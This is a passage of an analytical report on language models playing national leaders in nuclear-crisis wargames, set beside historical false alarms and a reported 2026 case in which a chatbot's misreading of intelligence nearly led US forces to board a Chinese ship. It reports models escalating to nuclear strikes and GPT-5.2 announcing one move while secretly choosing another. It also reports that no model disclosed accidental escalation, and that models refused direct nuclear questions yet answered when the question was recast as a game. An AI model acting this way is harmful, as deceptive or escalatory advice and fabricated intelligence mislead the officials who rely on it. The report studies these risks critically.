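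Governments have acted on some of the gaps, though not necessarily because of the games. Players in 2025 wanted a back channel to Beijing, and in September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents. Players also wanted the government to be able to test models independently, but the American testing centre's budget is still small. Britain's government was slow to act on the lessons of its pandemic exercises, which is a discouraging precedent.

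## What do language models decide when they play national leaders?

Leaders and their officials have little time for exercises, so some researchers give the leader's role to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They can run the same crisis hundreds of times, change one detail at a time, and read the reasoning the model produces before each move. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses this method but does not claim that models mirror human decision-makers. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), George Mason University's National Security Institute had an AI system play Russia in a game about a war in the Arctic, because human experts who play the enemy are expensive and scarce.

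Real leaders may also receive advice from language models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that models could still shape the assessments and options that reach those people. American intelligence officers already practise making decisions with AI assistants in war games, according to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal.

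### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

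Three of the seven scenarios, a test of an alliance and two contests between a rising and a declining power, had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns and covered a race for minerals, fear of a first strike, a threat to the regime and a standoff over territory.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn.

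The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear. Payne showed the models a description of each action but hid its numerical value, which ranged from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres). A single nuclear strike on a military target had a value of 450. The side that chose the action with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game.

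Payne also built in accidents. Any nuclear-level action, including a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps further up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

### Three turns between GPT-5.2 and Gemini

In one game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 played against Gemini with a 20-turn deadline. The instructions warned that defeat could mean prison or execution for the leadership, and that "all options must be considered". By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory.

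On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), and did. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). Gemini could see this record of threats without action and predicted an all-out conventional effort for turn 19.

GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on the battlefield, with a threat of worse (725). It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then moved the action up three steps to 1000, and the game ended in Gemini's defeat. Some of the paper's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text explains that it did not.

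Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not following through. But GPT-5.2's choice on turn 19 matched its announcement for that turn, which Gemini could not yet see. Gemini may simply have put too much weight on the earlier pattern.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Limited nuclear use (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | All-out war (1000) |
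|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is the share of a model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level, counting both sides when it played itself. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident.

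Payne reports limited nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic attack in 76%. The 95% figure covers every action at 450 or above on the ladder, including threatening cities (850) and preparing a final strike (950), so it may include games in which no player fired a nuclear weapon.

Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more common than counting by decision does. The average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. If the chance were about 9%, the figure would be 95%.

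Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and Scale AI, counted single answers instead, collecting about 380,000 from eight models given many versions of 151 scenarios. On questions about how far to escalate, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. The highest rate for nuclear use alone was 1.9%, from a newer Gemini model than the one Payne tested. The scenarios differ too much from Payne's to compare the results directly, but a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike in a single answer could still launch one in many long games.

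Payne was also alarmed that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The scoring explains at least part of this. A model that made a concession would lose territory unless its opponent conceded as much, whereas a real leader can get something in return.

### What causes the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got different results from a wargame they describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. At first the AI players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

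League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other causes. The models in their games also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows how much of the escalation comes from the model and how much from the design of the game.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' training texts are responsible. Classic works on nuclear strategy contain long analyses of threats and resolve, and to deter enemies, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less public writing explains how to accept defeat or stop a war after limited nuclear use. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why League and Dawson's players kept the peace until one side had a goal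 to pursue.

Payne suggests that later training, in which people rate a model's answers and so reward restraint, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline could overcome. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline.

The scoring could produce the same change. On the last turn, a side that is behind loses if both choose the same action, so it must choose a higher one than its opponent. A narrow defeat after a quiet game counts the same as a defeat after a nuclear exchange, so a player trying only to win should risk escalating. The deadline games also had more frightening instructions, including, in the first-strike scenario, that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios.

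No single cause explains all of Payne's results. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 on the escalation scale. The rules were the same, so the models must have made some difference. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in other scenarios, so its training can't fully explain the results.

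### What earlier and later studies found

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as decision-makers for invented nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. AI companies have since replaced those models, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones. Concerns about automated wargames predate today's chatbots. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cites a 2021 study in which heavily computerised games were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

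Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options, but the models were still significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to Payne's summary. Newer models have also replaced the ones in this study.

Later comparisons are more mixed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four crises for which there were human results. The models' choices were close to people's in the first rounds and then diverged. The models' explanations mostly emphasised stability and cooperation. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI-run US National Security Council with a human one in a game about Taiwan. The Americans playing China moved more aggressively against the AI council, apparently because it seemed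 to be minimising confrontation. The human council gave up two small islands but escorted ships through China's blockade.

Models may also repeat history instead of working out what to do. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports that 93% of the paths in a simulated Cuban Missile Crisis ended in de-escalation. The real crisis of 1962 ended the same way, and any model trained on history books was trained on accounts of it, so this result may also be repetition.

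### Do the results apply to human leaders?

A model in these games can't die or lose family in a nuclear war, lose an election, or be abandoned by a real ally. Payne suggests that the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which models lack. He also considers the less comforting possibility that this reluctance has lasted since 1945 because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it. His games can't show which explanation is right, because no people played them.

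The models' responses also repeated language from their instructions. Gemini's responses described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool and its style as "intuitive with bravado". Payne presents this as a strategy like Richard Nixon's attempt to seem mad, but the phrase "intuitive with bravado" appears in the profile of one of the two leaders. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own habits. That supports his claim that the models differ, but it doesn't show that Gemini came up with the strategy itself.

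Running more games would not solve this problem. Even a thousand runs, which can measure very precisely what one model does under one set of rules, can't show whether a president would do the same. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games are evidence about language models and provide little evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how strange people are.

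These games are therefore weak evidence about any of the three explanations of how leaders respond to warnings. If a model escalates under a deadline, for example, it doesn't follow that a busy prime minister would.

### What advice might a leader receive?

The games are better evidence about the advice a leader might get than about what the leader would decide. If an aide asks a language model for options during a crisis, the games can help predict its answer without assuming that the model would decide as a president would.

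The advice could depend heavily on chance and wording. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. An aide who describes a crisis as a fight for survival could therefore get more aggressive advice without realising why.

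*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in a game about a fictional resource and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore exaggerate how often a model would recommend a strike to an aide who asks directly.

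Accidents occurred in 18 of Payne's 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. A leader whose forces had fired by mistake would want an adviser to suggest that option first.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* warns that people can become complacent when they rely on automated advice, and that having less time to decide may make this worse. A leader dealing with two crises would have less time to question a model's recommendation, so bad advice could be more dangerous, though leaders might not follow the advice.

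Aides can reduce the risk by asking several models the same question, several times and in different words, and by telling the leader when the answers differ. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explores other simple ways to limit escalation, though it tested only one small model. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, proposes a stricter rule that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response unless outsiders can audit the case that it is safe.

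The evidence about advice has limits too. Jensen and colleagues made the models choose from fixed options, whereas a real aide would probably request a memo and could ask follow-up questions. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that Payne did not use the companies' top models, which one might expect a defence ministry to use.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

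League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and changing only whether the game sets a goal and whether players choose from a list. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

Researchers could also vary the deadline and the scoring rule that rewards escalation. Four features with two settings each make 16 versions of the game. Running each version 25 times would give 400 runs, with 200 at each setting of every feature. If the rate of nuclear use differed by much more than 10 percentage points between a feature's two settings, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

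If nuclear use fell sharply when escalating no longer gained territory, the scoring would be an important cause. If it rose with a deadline even when the scoring did not reward escalation, Payne's explanation would look stronger. Repeating the experiment with other models, and with reworded instructions but the same rules, would show how much the results depend on the model and on the prompt. Testing the same model before and after it was trained on people's ratings of its answers would help separate the effect of that training from the effect of the texts it learned from.

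National security experts should play some of the same versions of the scenario, including those with the most and least pressure to escalate. If they also used nuclear weapons under a deadline, the scenario would explain the models' choices better than anything peculiar to AI. The experts' results would still have the usual limits of tabletop exercises.

Researchers could also test models by asking them to advise a leader who receives a warning about advanced AI during a war. If the models recommended postponing the AI warning only when the prompt mentioned the war, aides would know that a competing crisis can distort the models' advice as well as take up the leader's time.

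## What do real alarms and near-misses show about escalation?

Presidents and commanders have faced real alarms in which a wrong guess could have started a war. Whether they escalated seems to have depended a good deal on how much time they had, whether anyone could check the information independently, and whether they could talk to the other side. Designers of simulated crises set these conditions in advance.

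### Cuba, October 1962

On Tuesday 16 October 1962, John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a small group of advisers, and they spent much of the first day discussing bombing. "We're going to take out these missiles," Kennedy said. By Saturday he had chosen a naval blockade instead, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. He announced it on Monday 22 October, after six days of private discussion.

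Kennedy had days to deliberate because Moscow did not know he had found the missiles in Cuba. Air force commanders could not promise that an air strike would destroy every missile, and George Ball of the State Department compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Kennedy could also start with a quarantine and still bomb later, but he could not undo an air strike.

Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. The historian Sheldon Stern, who used the recordings for *Averting "The Final Failure"* (2003), found that Kennedy often resisted his advisers' pressure to use force. On 27 October most of them opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, but he kept returning to the idea. The tapes also show Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, taking a harder line than he later claimed in his memoir. However, Kennedy knew the tape was running, and he did not record the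 20 October meeting at which he settled on the quarantine.

If Kennedy's advisers had stopped after two hours, the length of a RAND game, they would probably have recommended an air strike. Such games may therefore be a fair guide to what officials first want to do, but a poor guide to what they would recommend after a week.

The crisis also suggests that leaders can deal with a danger even when their agenda is crowded. China and India went to war on 20 October, and congressional elections were two weeks away. Neither kept Kennedy from dealing with Cuba, probably because he had photographs of the missiles and knew they would soon be ready to fire.

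### NORAD, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. The missiles came from a recorded exercise scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. According to an American diplomatic account from the time, cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Fighter aircraft had already taken off, but they carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

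Diplomats had reason to make the episode sound orderly. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan adds that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. The alarm stopped because NORAD's officers could look directly at data from satellites and radars, which did not depend on the faulty computer display and showed no missiles.

The alarm apparently did not reach Jimmy Carter before it was over. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, writes in his memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at night reporting that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning the president when another call cancelled the warning. It is unclear whether this happened in November 1979 or during another false alarm in June 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip. Either way, Carter would have had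 only a few minutes to decide.

Nobody in Washington consulted Moscow during those minutes. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter several days later to complain about the danger of such errors. NORAD then built a separate site for testing, so its staff would no longer run exercises on the live system.

### Able Archer, November 1983

In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which its staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner two months earlier, and American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet intelligence had been looking since 1981 for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack.

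Eurasia Review notes that Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures during the exercise, including putting some air units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the alert level in response. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack, though it was unsure how widespread the fear was among them. It judged that the American officers had done the right thing "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

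Historians disagree about how close war came. Nate Jones, in *Able Archer 83* (2016), takes the Soviet fear seriously and relies partly on that review. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses Soviet-bloc records to argue that Moscow watched the exercise closely but never expected an attack. American intelligence agencies reached a similar view in 1984. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported real alarm in Moscow, but he worked in London and did not see what the leadership was deciding.

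Raised alert levels are consistent with both readings, since a cautious general might order them without expecting war. There is fairly good evidence that some Soviet officials were frightened, but little evidence that anyone was close to ordering an attack.

Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended it. In his 1990 memoir he recalled being surprised to learn that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans". In January 1984 he gave a noticeably warmer speech about relations with Moscow. Able Archer may not have caused this change. Reagan had also recently seen a television film about nuclear war and received a briefing on American war plans, and he had written to Soviet leaders about reducing tensions well before the exercise.

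### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that the American military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. It did so because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

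Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary of how the error spread. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. The second step may have mattered as much as the first, because the report looked ordinary and the officers who received it, according to Hindustan Times, treated it as regular intelligence.

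Shortly before the operation, officials found the mistake in the intelligence when they went back to the original data and saw that it did not fit the description of the cargo, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine news report.

Almost everything known about the incident comes from people CNN did not name.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
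| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The report "almost started a war" | One unnamed source |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in American intelligence | One unnamed source |
| The ship's name, the date, the actual cargo and the chatbot used | Not public |

Some accounts say the ship was bound for Iran, but AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* points out that CNN did not give a destination. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Later, in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to rigorous verification.

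The published accounts also don't establish whether anyone told Donald Trump. He may well have known, since a decision to board a Chinese ship by force would normally go high up, and he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. But it is equally possible that officers found the error before the plan reached him.

The claim that the report almost started a war is the weakest part of the story. American sailors might have boarded the ship, found nothing and left Washington to apologise, or China might have responded with force. Perfil concludes that too little information is public to say whether a clash would have followed.

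Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Democrats Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and an American strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated maps. They sent the request to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, who also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The three senators are an exception to Biddle's (2026) complaint, in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, that politicians and the press were too preoccupied with rogue AI to care. Their request makes an official account more likely, but it is not separate evidence that the events happened, because the senators were relying on press reports.

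### Time, checks and contact

| Case | Time | Check | Contact with the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Six days in private, then six in public | Repeated flights over Cuba, advisers who disagreed | Letters, broadcasts and a secret meeting |
| NORAD, 1979 | About six minutes | Satellites and radars | A Soviet complaint afterwards |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Several days | Each side watched the other's forces | No known talks about the exercise |
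| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown, but the aircraft were already up | A second look at the original intelligence | None reported |

Independent checks have the best record. In 1979 they ended the alarm even though there was almost no time and no contact with Moscow, and in 2026 a check apparently stopped the boarding. Checking was harder in 1983, because the Soviet Union could see NATO's preparations but no satellite could show that they were only for an exercise.

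Contact between governments helps most when they are unsure of each other's intentions. On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador privately that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed if Moscow kept the promise secret. The next day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba. Messages between the two governments had sometimes taken half a day to arrive, so the following year they set up a direct line. Such a line helps only if leaders use it, and neither side is known to have used it to ask about Able Archer.

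The effects of time are more mixed. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had time to change their minds, but armed forces also spent longer close together on high alert. If the chance of a serious accident had been 1% a day, the chance over thirteen days would have been about 12%. More time is clearly useful before anyone moves forces, but it may not be afterwards.

### Did the leaders just get lucky?

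Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had wanted to bomb the Cuban missile sites, later attributed Kennedy's success to "plain dumb luck". He had a point, because careful discussion in the White House couldn't address dangers that nobody there knew about. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare the weapon and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy's advisers also didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons.

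The peaceful outcomes of the four cases are weak evidence of how safe the procedures were. If each case had had a one-in-five chance of leading to war, all four would still have ended peacefully about 41% of the time. The sample may also be biased, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to study the case that went wrong.

Smaller errors can partly avoid this problem, because people survive to investigate them. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew had only minutes and believed the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. In January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American troops in Iraq, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Both crews had little time and made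 no effective check, which supports the pattern in the larger cases. The *Vincennes* case is more worrying because the crew had the correct information and misread it.

One exception came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain publicly. Pakistan did not retaliate, although it complained that India had not used the two countries' military hotline. The missile was unarmed and nobody died, so restraint was easier than it would have been after a deadly strike. Time, checks and contact seem to reduce the chance of escalation, but four famous cases and a few shootdowns are too few to show by how much.

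### How AI changes the pattern

AI could leave people less time to look for mistakes. Officials told CNN that the spread of AI was pressuring analysts to produce intelligence faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy would give advanced AI tools to the department's three million staff, and CNN's sources said there was no single standard for checking what the tools produce.

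Faster analysis could instead give leaders more time to think, and a model could compare a draft report with the original manifest. But that depends on people using the time they save to check the work. Research at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people who use language models examine the results less and sometimes follow the AI even when they know it is wrong, according to Defense One. If analysts behave the same way, requiring a person to approve each report would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

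A more specific danger is that several documents can repeat the same error. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way, so an officer sees three documents that agree, all based on the same fictional strike.

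Agreement between copies of the same report proves little, as does agreement between advisers who have all read the same company's test results. Three independent reports that each have a 10% chance of being wrong will all be wrong one time in 1,000, but a report and two copies of it will all be wrong one time in ten. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article which warns that if the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces all rely on the same underlying models, they could each make the same mistake and take it for independent agreement. In 1979 the satellites and radars were useful because they did not share the computer's error.

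Eurasia Review recommends that every AI-generated document carry a permanent record of where its claims came from, and that exercise systems have no permission to issue real orders. NORAD learned much the same lesson when it moved its tests off the live system. Eurasia Review also recommends that organisers deliberately remove an exercise label to see who notices. Critics say such controls would make exercises slow and artificial, but the disruption from a few deliberate tests would be minor compared with a mistaken attack.

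AI also makes it harder to know who is responsible for an attack. Kennedy knew whose missiles were in Cuba, and NORAD's officers only had to find out whether there were any missiles. Sensors that confirmed an attack by AI agents would not show whether it came from a foreign government, criminals or a company that had lost control of a test. The same doubt divided players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game.

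The new incident channel lets Washington and Beijing ask each other about an incident, but the government being asked might not know what its own companies' systems were doing. To be believed, it might also have to hand over records of what its AI systems had done, and those records could reveal abilities it wanted to keep secret. This problem was milder for Kennedy when he released spy-plane photographs to prove his case, because they showed Soviet weapons rather than American ones.
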